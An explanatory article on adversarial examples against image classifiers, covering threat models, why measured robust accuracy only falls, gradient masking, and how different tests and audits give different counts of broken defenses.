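# Counting broken defenses against adversarial examples

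## Adversarial examples, defenses and why their scores can only fall

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures. The attacker changes the pixels so little that the picture looks the same to a person, but the model returns a different label. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) credits the discovery to earlier work by Szegedy and colleagues, who found the weakness in several kinds of model. Researchers have since published hundreds of defenses, which are training methods, model changes or filters that they say keep a model accurate on such inputs or detect them. Other researchers attacked some of these defenses and found that many do not work. It is hard to count how many, largely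 because of how the field measures robustness.

### A cat, and the limit of 8/255

In *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, Anish Athalye writes code to alter a photograph of a cat that Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, labels correctly. Athalye picks "guacamole" as the target label and repeats two steps a hundred times. The first changes every pixel slightly to make "guacamole" more probable. The second pulls back any pixel that has moved more than 2/255 (two units on the 0-to-255 scale that digital images usually use for color values) from its original value. By the end, the model gives "guacamole" a probability of about 99%, and the picture still looks exactly like the cat.

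The direction for each nudge comes from the gradient, a list of slopes that measure how fast the model's output changes as each pixel changes. The gradient is quick to compute, because training a network relies on the same calculation.

Goodfellow and colleagues offer a reason why such small changes suffice. Suppose a model multiplies each of *n* input values by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have average size *m*. An attacker who shifts every value by ε, up or down to match the sign of its weight, raises the total by ε*mn*. That product grows with the number of input values, which is 268,203 for the cat picture, even though no value changes by more than ε.

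The usual limit in research is a little looser than Athalye's. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses 8/255, about 3% of the range, for CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. It uses 4/255 for ImageNet, a larger collection with a thousand classes. The field chose these limits so that the correct label should stay the same after any permitted change. Much larger limits would make the test pointless, because at 0.5, half the range, an attacker can turn any picture plain gray, and no model could do better than guess.

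A limit of this kind is one part of a threat model, the stated limits on the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals (any wrong label, or one particular wrong label), capabilities (how far each pixel may move) and knowledge. Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the model, its weights and how the defense works. Security researchers in other fields have long made the same assumption, because system designs tend to leak. Attacks must also stay within the threat model to count. If a defense is claimed to be safe up to some distance, an attack that succeeds only beyond that distance may be useful research, but it does not break the defense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) rules out limits on the attacker's computing time, since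 a model does not become more robust when finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

### Kinds of defense

Adversarial training generates adversarial examples while the model is learning and trains it to label them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues tried a low-compute version on handwritten digits, which cut the error rate on one-step attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) introduced the stronger version, which uses many-step attacks and which most successful defenses have since built on.

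Detection adds a check that flags suspicious inputs before or alongside the classifier. One detector measures the distance from an input to its neighbors in the data, on the assumption that this distance differs for adversarial examples.

Input purification tries to remove adversarial changes from an image before classification. PixelDefend, for instance, uses a generative model that estimates how probable an image is. It searches close to the input for a more probable image and passes that image to the classifier.

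Certified defenses have a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit succeeds on given inputs. The proofs don't cover other inputs. Carlini and colleagues judged in 2019 that the best uncertified defenses often had far higher estimated robustness than certified ones.

Many defenses combine these ideas or add randomness to them. Adversarial training has held up best. *QShield* (2026), a study of hybrid quantum and classical networks, still lists it among the most reliable defenses.

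### Two scores, one of them a ceiling

Papers on defenses normally report clean accuracy and robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Reported robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried within the threat model. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes reporting both as standard and warns that robust accuracy is very sensitive to how the evaluator sets up the attack.

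*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy for the most robust CIFAR-10 model on a public leaderboard at the 8/255 limit. The model mislabels about one picture in sixteen without an attack and about one in four under attack. The best model without any defense reaches 99.5% clean accuracy.

Ideally, robust accuracy would count a picture only if the model is right for every permitted change to it. Nobody can check that directly for a large network, and Croce and colleagues note that the exact computation is NP-hard (in practice, infeasible at scale) even for networks with a single layer. So researchers run attacks and count the pictures the model still gets right, which is the less strict measure that papers report.

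That procedure has a direction built into it. Let $A$ be the set of attacks tried so far, and let $c(x,a)$ be 1 if the model still labels picture $x$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 if it does not. Over $n$ test pictures,

$$\text{measured robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\ \min_{a \in A} c(x,a).$$

Adding a new attack to $A$ can lower the minimum for a picture from 1 to 0, but it cannot raise it from 0 to 1, because the altered picture that fooled the model still exists. The average can therefore only fall or stay the same. The ideal figure takes the minimum over every permitted change, including those nobody has found, so every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on it.

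*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) illustrates the minimum by combining four attacks into a package called AutoAttack. Two follow gradients but use different objectives (cross-entropy and logit ratio in the table below), FAB searches for the smallest change that flips the label, and Square makes random changes without using gradients. The table gives the results, in percentages, for four CIFAR-10 models at 8/255: the adversarially trained model from Mądry's group, and models by Qin and colleagues, Zhang and Xu, and Pang and colleagues.

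| Model | Clean | Cross-entropy | Logit ratio | FAB | Square | All four combined | Defense's own paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Qin and colleagues | 86.28 | 55.70 | 52.85 | 53.28 | 60.01 | 52.84 | 52.81 |
| Zhang and Xu | 90.25 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 | 68.7 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |

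In the first row, the combined score is lower than any single attack's because the attacks succeed on partly different images, and the formula takes the minimum for each image before averaging. The combined score is 0.24 points below that of the best single attack, a difference of 24 images out of the 10,000 in CIFAR-10's test set. In the last row, an evaluator who ran only the first attack would have reported 89% robust accuracy, but two of the other attacks reduced it to zero.

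The best known figure for Qin and colleagues' model is still the original 52.81%, although the later evaluation came out 0.03 points higher. The original attack used far more computation, and a higher score from a later attack doesn't cancel its result.

The rule holds only for one fixed model on one fixed set of pictures, because retraining makes a new model with a new score. If an attack turns out to have exceeded the threat model, it has to be removed from the set of attacks, which can raise the score again. Randomized defenses need a different definition of robust accuracy, because the same picture can get different labels on different runs.

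Attacks give only an upper bound on a defense's robust accuracy, but a proof can give a lower bound. One model for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and Croce and Hein's attacks reduced its measured robust accuracy to 93.96%. The true value therefore lies within a range of 0.64 points. Few defenses have bounds this close together. Most have only an upper bound, and how far it is above the true value depends on how good the attacks were.

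### Gradient masking

An attack can miss adversarial examples because of how the defense works. Suppose a defense tries to remove small changes by rounding every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the nearest tenth before classification. If a pixel changes from 0.52 to 0.521, the model receives 0.5 both times. Its output stays the same, so the gradient for that pixel is zero. The same is true of almost every other pixel, so an attack that follows the gradient has no direction to move in. It returns the original picture, which is then counted as robust.

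The limit of 8/255 is about 0.031, though, which is enough to move the pixel from 0.52 to 0.551, and that rounds to 0.6. The model's input has changed by 0.1, about three times as much as the attacker changed the picture. Rounding does block some changes, since a pixel at exactly 0.50 cannot reach the next step. Adversarial examples can still exist within the limit, but the defense has made them hard to find with gradient-based attacks. Making a model harder to attack in this way without making it more robust is called gradient masking.

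To get past the rounding, Athalye and colleagues run the picture through the rounding step as usual but compute the gradient as if that step returned its input unchanged. This replaces the true slope of zero with a slope of one. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but it is good enough over many steps.

They used the trick on real defenses of this type, and a smoother variant of it on thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros (with ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000). The paper that introduced thermometer encoding included an attack designed for it, and reported 50% robust accuracy for the encoding alone and 80% when combined with adversarial training. The new attack reduced these to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding scored 47% in the same study, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust. The original results already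 contained a warning sign, because adversarial examples copied over from a different model had cut accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full access to the defense had left it at 80%. An attacker who knows more should never do worse, and when that happens masking is the likely explanation.

Athalye and colleagues' attack on thermometer encoding was adaptive, meaning that they designed it for that particular defense, knowing how it worked. Carlini and colleagues consider adaptive attacks central to any evaluation, because researchers have tuned off-the-shelf attacks only on older defenses, and these have a good chance of failing on a new one. For example, Athalye's first version of the cat picture stopped working when it was tilted by 22.5 degrees, so a defense that rotated its inputs would have looked excellent. Athalye then adapted the attack by raising the limit to 8/255 and averaging the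 gradient over random rotations, and the classifier still labeled the new picture guacamole when it was rotated.

Masking can be unintentional, and it still occurs. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, calls the problem "still evolving" and cites work by Kassis and colleagues on purifiers built from diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. Evaluators had been computing incorrect gradients through those purifiers too.

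### A negative goal

Athalye and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that an attacker needs one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does. A year later Carlini and colleagues, Athalye among them, called adversarial robustness a "negative goal" for this reason. The evidence that a defense is robust is a record of failed attacks, and it is only as strong as those attacks were. In their example from ordinary random testing, a million tests of a system that fails once in a billion tries have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. Mądry and colleagues also acknowledged that one can "never be certain" that an attack has found the worst case.

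A rising score therefore does not establish progress, because a higher number in a newer paper can come from a sturdier model or a weaker attack. For example, under the same four attacks, Zhang and Xu's newer model scores about 7.6 points lower than the model from Mądry's group. Yet Zhang and Xu's 68.7% in the table is more than 21 points higher than the 47.04% that Mądry's group had reported.

Carlini and colleagues argue that if a defense was first reported at 99% and a later attack brought it to 80%, everyone afterwards should cite 80%, because "the original result is wrong." But the lower figure normally appears in the attacker's paper, perhaps years later, while the defense's own paper still shows the higher one. The thermometer encoding paper, for example, gives the original 80%, not the later 30%. Readers can tell which claims still hold only if somebody records the later attacks next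 to the claims they affect, as the website RobustML set out to do.

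## What counts as one defense, and what counts as broken

Counts of broken defenses use different units, so the same body of work produces different totals. RobustML, which lists later attacks next to the claims they affect, gives each claim its own row. A claim is an accuracy figure for one dataset and one threat model, so a paper with provable guarantees on three datasets fills three rows. The counts also differ in how far a score has to fall before a defense is considered broken.

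### Papers, ideas, implementations and models

The RobustBench leaderboard ranks trained models. Its CIFAR-10 table at 8/255 lists 98 defended models from 68 works, and five of those models come from one work on data augmentation.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts implementations. The benchmark tests whether AI language models can break defenses on their own, and it includes 51 implementations from 46 papers, in 40 code repositories. Some papers propose more than one defense, and others have two implementations, one by the original authors and one by someone else.

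Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, came closer to counting ideas. They attacked thirteen defenses, and when two candidates used the same idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way, they chose only one. They later found that some of the thirteen still failed in similar ways.

Papers that propose several methods are hard to count under any of these rules. Guo and colleagues published five ways of transforming an image before classification, including JPEG compression and rebuilding the picture from patches of clean images. Athalye and colleagues bypassed each of the five separately but counted the paper as one defense.

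A paper by Pang and colleagues, which proposes a new training objective, is even harder to count. Croce and Hein attacked two models from the paper and list both in their table. They reduced the robust accuracy of the first, which uses the new objective alone, to zero. The second adds adversarial training, and its robust accuracy fell from 55.0% to 43.48%. RobustBench lists only the second model, so the leaderboard doesn't show the zero. Tramèr and colleagues include the paper once, as circumvented.

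Adversarial training raises the same problem on a larger scale, because it has dozens of published variants. Carlini, Rando and colleagues treat these as nearly one defense. They think the variants differ in details that matter for training but not for an attacker, so an attack on one would very likely work on the others, and they kept only one or a few. That makes sense in a benchmark for attackers, which would otherwise test the same skill repeatedly. It suits a count of false claims less well, because merging the variants can hide large failures. In Croce and Hein's tests, accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 62.5% to 59.53% for a model trained with extra unlabeled data, and from a claimed 66.9% to 26.93% for a model from a paper on "bilateral" adversarial training.

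Merging defenses can also raise the failure rate. Of the nine defenses in Athalye and colleagues' 2018 study, only the two forms of adversarial training kept their claimed robustness under the attacks. The failure rate is seven out of nine, or 78%, if those two count separately, and seven out of eight, or 88%, if they count as one.

Papers are probably the most practical unit for measuring the failure rate of published defenses. Conferences accept papers and databases list them, so both the failures and the total can be counted in papers. This requires a rule for papers with several defenses, such as judging each paper by its main claim. Ideas are a better unit for counting how many approaches have survived. A failure rate should not mix units, for instance by dividing the number of broken models by the number of published papers.

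### Three tests for a break

Let $r$ be a defense's robust accuracy after the re-test, $r_{\text{claim}}$ the figure its authors published, $c$ its clean accuracy, and $r_0$ the robust accuracy of a baseline model without the defense. Three tests are in use:

$$\text{below claim: } r < r_{\text{claim}} \qquad \text{half of clean: } r < \tfrac{c}{2} \qquad \text{no gain: } r \le r_0$$

The below-claim test checks whether the published number holds. In practice people apply it with a margin, since a better attack lowers almost every number a little, but they rarely say how large the margin is. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, say only that they reduced accuracy "substantially".

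*AutoAdvExBench* scores an attack as successful if it reduces a defense's accuracy to less than half of what it is with no attack. The defenses in the benchmark average 85.8% accuracy with no attack, so the threshold for a typical one is about 43%. Carlini, Rando and colleagues offer this rule for cases where someone insists on a single number, but they would rather plot the robust accuracy of every defense in order. They also warn that falling below the threshold does not mean a defense is definitively broken.

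The no-gain test compares a defended model with an undefended one. RobustBench's undefended CIFAR-10 model has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy, so a defense passes against that baseline if it keeps even a few points of robust accuracy. Most of the thirteen defenses in Tramèr and colleagues' study fail this test because the attacks reduced their accuracy to that of a baseline model.

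### The tests applied to three defenses

Three defenses show how the tests can give different results. The first is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. The second is a version of it that takes less compute, which Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Training for Free!*. The third is thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training, which Buckman, Roy and colleagues proposed in *Thermometer Encoding*. In the table, the clean and re-tested figures for the first two come from RobustBench. For thermometer encoding, the clean and claimed figures come from RobustML, and the re-tested figure comes from Athalye and colleagues. All accuracies are percentages on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 or very close to it.

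| Defense | Clean | Claimed | Re-tested | Below claim? | Below half of clean? | No gain over baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 46 | 44.04 | Yes, by 2 points | No (half is 43.57) | No (undefended model: 0) |
| Shafahi and colleagues | 86.11 | 46.19 | 41.47 | Yes, by 4.7 points | Yes (half is 43.06) | No (undefended model: 0) |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 90 | 79 | 30 | Yes, by 49 points | Yes (half is 45) | Yes (adversarial training alone: 47) |

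Mądry and colleagues' model fails only the below-claim test. Their paper gives 45.8% under its hardest attack, which the introduction rounds to 46%. But RobustBench appears to have tested a different model, one the group trained for a public contest. They kept its weights secret at first and released them in December 2017. The contest page, *cifar10 challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), lists that model at 47.04% under the same kind of attack. Croce and Hein compare their result with this figure, so the like-for-like drop is 3.00 points.

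Shafahi and colleagues tested the group's other public model and measured 87.25% clean accuracy and 45.84% robust accuracy, which matches the paper. If that model also lost three points under the newer attacks, its robust accuracy would be 42.84%, less than half its clean accuracy (43.63%). So whether the best-known version of adversarial training passes the half-of-clean test may depend on which of the group's public models is used.

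It also seems harsh to call Mądry and colleagues' claim false. They invited people to attack their models and published the results, and by August 2018 an outsider had reduced the contest model's accuracy to 44.71%.

Shafahi and colleagues wanted to make adversarial training faster, not to raise its score. The standard method is slow because it builds an attack for every batch of pictures before learning from it. Their method uses the gradient from the learning step to update the attack as well, and goes over each batch several times in a row. Training took 785 minutes, compared with 5,418 for the standard method and 780 for no defense at all. The defense fails the half-of-clean test by 1.6 points, but calling it "broken" is plainly wrong, because it still gets about 41 in a hundred attacked pictures right, where an undefended model gets none, and it adds almost no training time.

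Small margins around the half-of-clean line don't mean much, because robust accuracy varies between training runs. It varied by about ±0.19 points when Shafahi and colleagues trained the same model five times. For comparison, Mądry and colleagues' model is 0.47 points above the line.

Thermometer encoding fails all three tests, but the finding of no gain depends on the baseline. Compared with an undefended model, 30% is a real improvement, but it comes from the adversarial training, which does better without the encoding. For a defense added to another, the fair baseline is the same model without the addition. Buckman and colleagues write in their abstract that models with the encoding "consistently have higher accuracy on adversarial examples", but the comparison with that baseline contradicts this.

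### Which question each test answers

On a larger set the totals are far apart. Croce and Hein's main table has 25 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, and their figures give these counts:

| Test | Broken, out of 25 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any drop below the claim | 24 | 96% |
| Below half of clean accuracy | 13 | 52% |
| More than 10 points below the claim | 9 | 36% |
| Robust accuracy under 0.3%, practically the same as no defense | 3 | 12% |

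Depending on the test for failure, a writer could honestly report that nearly all of these models failed under the same attacks or that about one in eight did. Readers can't interpret either figure well without knowing which test was used.

The below-claim test checks whether the published claim was false. It needs a margin to separate slightly optimistic claims from badly wrong ones. The no-gain test checks whether the method is useless, at least in the form tested. Tramèr and colleagues say that some versions of the techniques they defeated may well improve robustness.

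The half-of-clean test doesn't properly settle either question. It is handy for sorting a large batch because it needs only two numbers, both of which an evaluator can measure without looking up the original claim or choosing a baseline. But a model that labels every CIFAR-10 picture "cat" is right 10% of the time with or without an attack. Its robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy, so it passes easily and even beats the undefended model.

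### Partial breaks

Defense-GAN, a purification method, replaces each picture with a similar one that an image generator can produce, then classifies the replacement. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the pictures the generator can produce. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would pass these through unchanged and score 0%. The real one finds only an imperfect match, which changes the pictures enough to make the attack fail. A second attack worked 45% of the time, leaving 55% robust accuracy.

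They called this a partial break, which seems right. The principle behind Defense-GAN had failed, but the implementation still resisted more than half the attacks. It passes the half-of-clean test whatever its clean accuracy, because half of that accuracy is at most 50%. If a tally has only two categories, its total will depend on where Defense-GAN goes. A separate category for partial breaks avoids this problem and marks the defenses where another attempt might settle whether they are broken.

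### Attacks outside the claimed limit

Mądry and colleagues' claim covers attacks that change each pixel by at most 8/255. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) instead measures the total change across the whole image, so a few pixels can change a lot. Athalye and colleagues note that training only against attacks within the per-pixel limit gives limited robustness under other measures. This limitation matters to anyone who wants to use the model, but it isn't evidence against the original claim.

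A mismatch between the perturbation limit in a claim and the one used in an attack is sometimes easy to miss. RobustML lists stochastic activation pruning, a defense that randomly switches off parts of the network, with a claim of 51% robust accuracy at 4/255. Athalye and colleagues' summary table gives 0%, but at 0.031, about twice that limit. At 0.015, just inside the claimed limit, they report 9%. The defense is broken in both cases, but 9% is the figure to record against the claim.

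### Detectors

A detector only has to flag an adversarial picture, so it can succeed even when the classifier is wrong. The claim made for a detector is therefore usually a detection rate. One defense that Tramèr and colleagues attacked adds random noise to a picture and checks whether the classifier's scores shift more than they would for an ordinary picture. It was claimed to catch 71.4% of adversarial examples at 8/255.

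Tramèr and colleagues altered pictures until the scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. The detector flagged 17% of these. When they also accounted for the noise, it flagged none, even though it flags some clean pictures by mistake.

The below-claim test applies directly to detection rates. For the no-gain test, the natural baseline is a detector that flags pictures at random with the same false-alarm rate, and this detector did worse than that baseline. The half-of-clean test needs another rule. If every flagged picture counts as a success, a detector that flags everything has perfect robust accuracy, so the evaluator has to count false alarms too.

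Some detectors may not belong in the count. Athalye and colleagues included the detector based on distances between neighbors, although its developers told them they had not intended it as a defense. They included it because the paper describing it argued that the method was hard to evade. Without it, their result would be six out of eight instead of seven out of nine.

### Certified defenses

A correct proof rules out a break within its limit, so the only way to refute a certified claim is to find a mistake in the proof or the code. Athalye and colleagues left out the two defenses in their pool that came with proofs. Including certified defenses in the total lowers the failure rate, so anyone reporting a count should state whether it includes them.

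Many certified models come with two claims, one from the proof and one from attacks, and the second can fail while the first holds. For example, the certified MNIST model that Croce and Hein tested had a reported accuracy under attack of 96.38%, which they lowered by 2.4 points. Strictly, the model fails the below-claim test on that figure, but its guarantee still holds.

The same paper has a CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench with 44.73% clean accuracy, 32.64% accuracy under attack and 32.24% proven accuracy. The model keeps 73% of its clean accuracy under attack, while Mądry and colleagues' model keeps 51%, so it passes the half-of-clean test by a much wider margin. But under attack it gets 11 fewer pictures in a hundred right than theirs does.

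### Breaking a copy

Attackers often work on a copy of a defense, and a copy can be weaker than the original. This is one reason for the warning in *AutoAdvExBench*, where Carlini, Rando and colleagues say they may have chosen poor settings or implemented simplified versions of some defenses. Croce and Hein used the original models where they could get them and otherwise trained new ones with the original authors' code. They retrained one of the three models near zero in the count above, the one at 0.26%.

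A good check on a reimplemented defense is to run the original paper's attack on it first. Athalye and colleagues did this with thermometer encoding, whose complete source code was not public at the time. Their version matched the claimed accuracy under that attack, which a poor copy probably would not have done.

An accurate result for one model may not hold for another model that uses the same defense. For example, k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tramèr and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained model with this defense and reduced its accuracy on adversarial examples from 50.0% to 0.16%. RobustBench lists the defense at 7.40% and mentions the 0.16% in a note. Both figures are correct, because the RobustBench entry is a different network.

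Tramèr and colleagues worked from the developers' code and offered the developers the attack code or the adversarial examples before publishing. The developers of twelve of the thirteen defenses agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

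## Studies that attacked a chosen set of defenses

An audit is a study in which outsiders select several published defenses and attack each one. Five audits of defenses for image classifiers appeared between 2017 and 2022, and most of the defenses they tested did badly. Audits are better evidence of how often defenses fail than attacks on single defenses, because a researcher who attacks just one has often picked it for looking weak. But an audit's results depend heavily on how the researchers chose the defenses.

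*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) attacked ten detectors. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues attacked nine defenses from a single conference, and in 2020, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen from several conferences. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2021) tested nine defenses against an attacker who cannot see inside the model. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine defenses that do extra computation on every picture they classify, either to clean up the picture or to adjust the model.

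| Audit | Defenses | How the researchers chose them | Result | Had the developers tried an adaptive attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 | Detectors from the first seven papers on detection | All 10 evaded | Almost none |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | All non-certified defenses at ICLR 2018 with a claim against full-knowledge attackers | 6 broken, 1 partly broken, 2 held | About a third |
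| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | Examples of different ideas, from three conference series | All 13 circumvented | Most, but at least 3 had not |
| Mahmood and colleagues, 2021 | 9 | Recent defenses that use different methods | On each of two datasets, 7 added less than 25 points of accuracy under attack | One had tried a similar black-box attack |
| Croce and colleagues, 2022 | 9 | Recent defenses that adapt at test time | All 9 below their claims, 5 no better than the model underneath | At least 4 |

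### A near-census and a set of examples

Athalye and colleagues chose from the defense papers accepted at ICLR 2018, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They included every defense whose developers claimed it would withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model, unless the claim came with a proof. This excluded three papers: the two with certified defenses, and one on a form of adversarial training, which made claims only about attackers without access to the model. They attacked the other nine.

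Anyone who applies the same rule to the conference program should get nearly the same nine papers. The rule doesn't depend on how weak a defense looks or how an attack turned out. The study is therefore close to a census, and its seven full or partial breaks out of nine are an actual count for that group rather than an estimate from a sample.

It falls a little short of one because the researchers included the detector based on distances between neighbors, which its developers had not meant as a defense, and left out three of the twelve relevant papers. Adding those three makes the count seven out of twelve, and it could rise by one at most, since a correct proof rules out a break.

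A census of one conference also covers only papers that passed its review, so the result doesn't extend to other conferences, rejected papers or preprints. The developers finished their defenses before Athalye and colleagues published general methods for getting past masked gradients. Later developers could test their defenses against those methods, so a different share of later defenses might fail.

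Carlini and Wagner used a similar rule a year earlier. They took the first seven papers that proposed detectors, which contained ten detectors in total. If their list of papers was complete, this was a full count of the field up to a certain date, although the field was less than two years old.

Tramèr and colleagues instead wanted to teach people how to design adaptive attacks, and their chapter on each defense ends with exercises. So they chose defenses that each illustrated some idea clearly, from papers accepted at ICLR or the other two main machine-learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS.

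Of the thirteen papers, five come from ICLR 2020, four from ICML 2019, two from NeurIPS 2019, and one each from NeurIPS 2018 and ICLR 2019. Tramèr and colleagues do not list the other defenses these conferences accepted, so there is no total to compare the thirteen with.

Their reasons for choosing particular defenses also varied. They chose k-Winners-Take-All because its developers had deliberately made gradients useless, an approach that earlier research had called fundamentally flawed. They chose a method called asymmetrical adversarial training because they expected it to resist their attacks and its developers "seemed to have done everything right". They chose one defense because it protects speech recognition instead of image classification. They chose another, which uses error-correcting codes to combine several networks, to see whether it would do better than a different combination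 of networks that had already failed.

The thirteen defenses weren't chosen at random, so breaking all of them doesn't give a failure rate for the defenses of 2018 to 2020. A second paper built on an idea already in the set usually had no chance of selection, however many such papers existed. None of the thirteen is a plain variant of adversarial training, the family of defenses that has held up best. Some of the choices favored defenses that looked weak and others favored ones that looked strong, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

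Tramèr and colleagues asked whether better testing by developers had made published claims reliable, and their result is still strong evidence that it had not. They reported on every defense they had initially selected, so readers would have known if several had held up. All thirteen had passed peer review at a leading conference, and most of the papers included an adaptive attack, yet none of the claims survived.

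The last two audits are harder to classify. Mahmood and colleagues picked defenses from 2018 or later, no two of which used exactly the same combination of methods. Croce and colleagues wanted a representative variety of the latest defenses in one narrow family. They left out older ones that others had already analyzed and newer ones that appeared during or after their work. Their nine defenses include two from preprints and one from a workshop paper, so the audit, like Carlini and Wagner's, covers work from slightly beyond the main conferences.

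### What the developers had already tried

According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost none of the developers in the 2017 audit had tried an adaptive attack, compared with one third in the 2018 audit and "nearly all" in their own. These shares are rough. Their paper mentions three defenses that were not tested this way, so at most ten of the thirteen were. Athalye and colleagues wrote that all nine papers in the 2018 audit argued for robustness against adaptive attacks.

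The two accounts differ partly because it's unclear how much effort counts as trying to break a defense. The paper introducing stochastic activation pruning tested it with a single-step attack. But the defense is randomized, so a single gradient reflects only one random draw and is a poor guide for an attack. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step, which was enough to break the defense.

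Another defense resizes each picture by a random amount and pads it with zeros in random places. Its developers attacked it using a small set of fixed resizings, which left 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack using many more resizings as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by averaging over random resizings, and accuracy fell to zero. They counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

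By 2022 the typical problem was a weak adaptive attack. For two of the nine defenses in that audit, the developers' adaptive attacks did no better than attacks that ignored the defense, which should have been a warning.

The 2022 audit also found a more mundane cause, a default setting in AutoAttack that returns the original picture when the attack fails. Several groups of developers had run AutoAttack on the model underneath their defense and then passed the resulting pictures to the full defense. Because the underlying models were already fairly robust, most of those pictures had not been altered at all. For one defense, Croce and colleagues measured 60.9% accuracy with the default setting and 52.2% when they kept the strongest altered version of every picture, even if it hadn't fooled the underlying model.

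Chen and colleagues, who developed another of the nine defenses, argued that an adaptive attack on it was infeasible because computing gradients through its optimization would be too hard. Croce and colleagues used an approximate gradient instead and reduced the defense's accuracy from 34.5% to 5.6%.

### Detectors that relied on the dataset

Carlini and Wagner tested each detector against up to three attackers: one who did not know about the detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew the method but not the trained parameters. With a stronger general-purpose attack, even the first attacker, who should be easy to stop, showed that six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their developers had believed. One detector caught 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and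 also flagged 28% of clean pictures.

Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack for each detector. Five of the detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. They measured how far they had to alter a picture, on average, to fool both the classifier and the detector, whereas most later studies measure accuracy at a fixed limit on that distance. On handwritten digits, the average distance was 2.05 without a defense and 2.26 with one of the detectors, an increase of 10%.

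A detector's results on handwritten digits may not carry over to other pictures. One detector used principal component analysis, which rewrites a picture as a sum of patterns, ordered from those that vary most across the dataset to those that hardly vary. It flagged adversarial examples because they used the last patterns much more than clean pictures did. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the borders of the pictures. The digits in MNIST are centered, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero, and attacks had raised them slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, and even on MNIST an attacker could avoid detection by leaving the last patterns unchanged.

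Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild many of the detectors because the developers of seven of the ten had not released their code, even when asked. This makes their figures a little less certain than those of Tramèr and colleagues, who had code for all thirteen defenses.

### One break, step by step

One of the thirteen defenses in the 2020 audit combines several networks and averages their predictions. Pang and colleagues, who presented it at ICML 2019, trained the networks to agree on the correct label but to spread the rest of their probability over different wrong labels. They hoped an altered picture that fooled one network would not fool the others. They reported 48.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255.

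Tramèr and colleagues first read the paper and found nothing about the training that seemed likely to mask gradients, so ordinary gradient attacks should have worked. But two results looked odd. At a limit of 0.02, the defense scored 30.4%, higher than the 27.8% of a leading adversarially trained model. Also, an attack that started from the original picture tended to do better than an otherwise identical attack that started from a random point nearby.

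Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the developers' attacks had stopped too early. The developers had used ten steps, each a tenth of the largest change allowed. A pixel could therefore reach the edge of the permitted range only if all ten steps moved it in the same direction, so the attack could not make up for a bad step. Tramèr and colleagues took the developers' code and trained models and changed the attack a little at a time.

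| Change to the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ten steps) | 48% |
| Make each step three times as large | 26% |
| Take 50 steps | 20% |
| Take 250 steps | 10% |
| Attack each picture three times | 7% |
| Add a different kind of attack | 5% |
| Repeat that attack on the remaining pictures | 0% |

Running the attack for more than 250 steps made no further difference, so by then it had probably found what it could. For the remaining pictures they used an attack by Brendel and colleagues, which instead starts with a heavily altered picture that the model already gets wrong and moves it back toward the original along the boundary between right and wrong answers. If the picture gets within the limit while the model is still wrong, it is an adversarial example.

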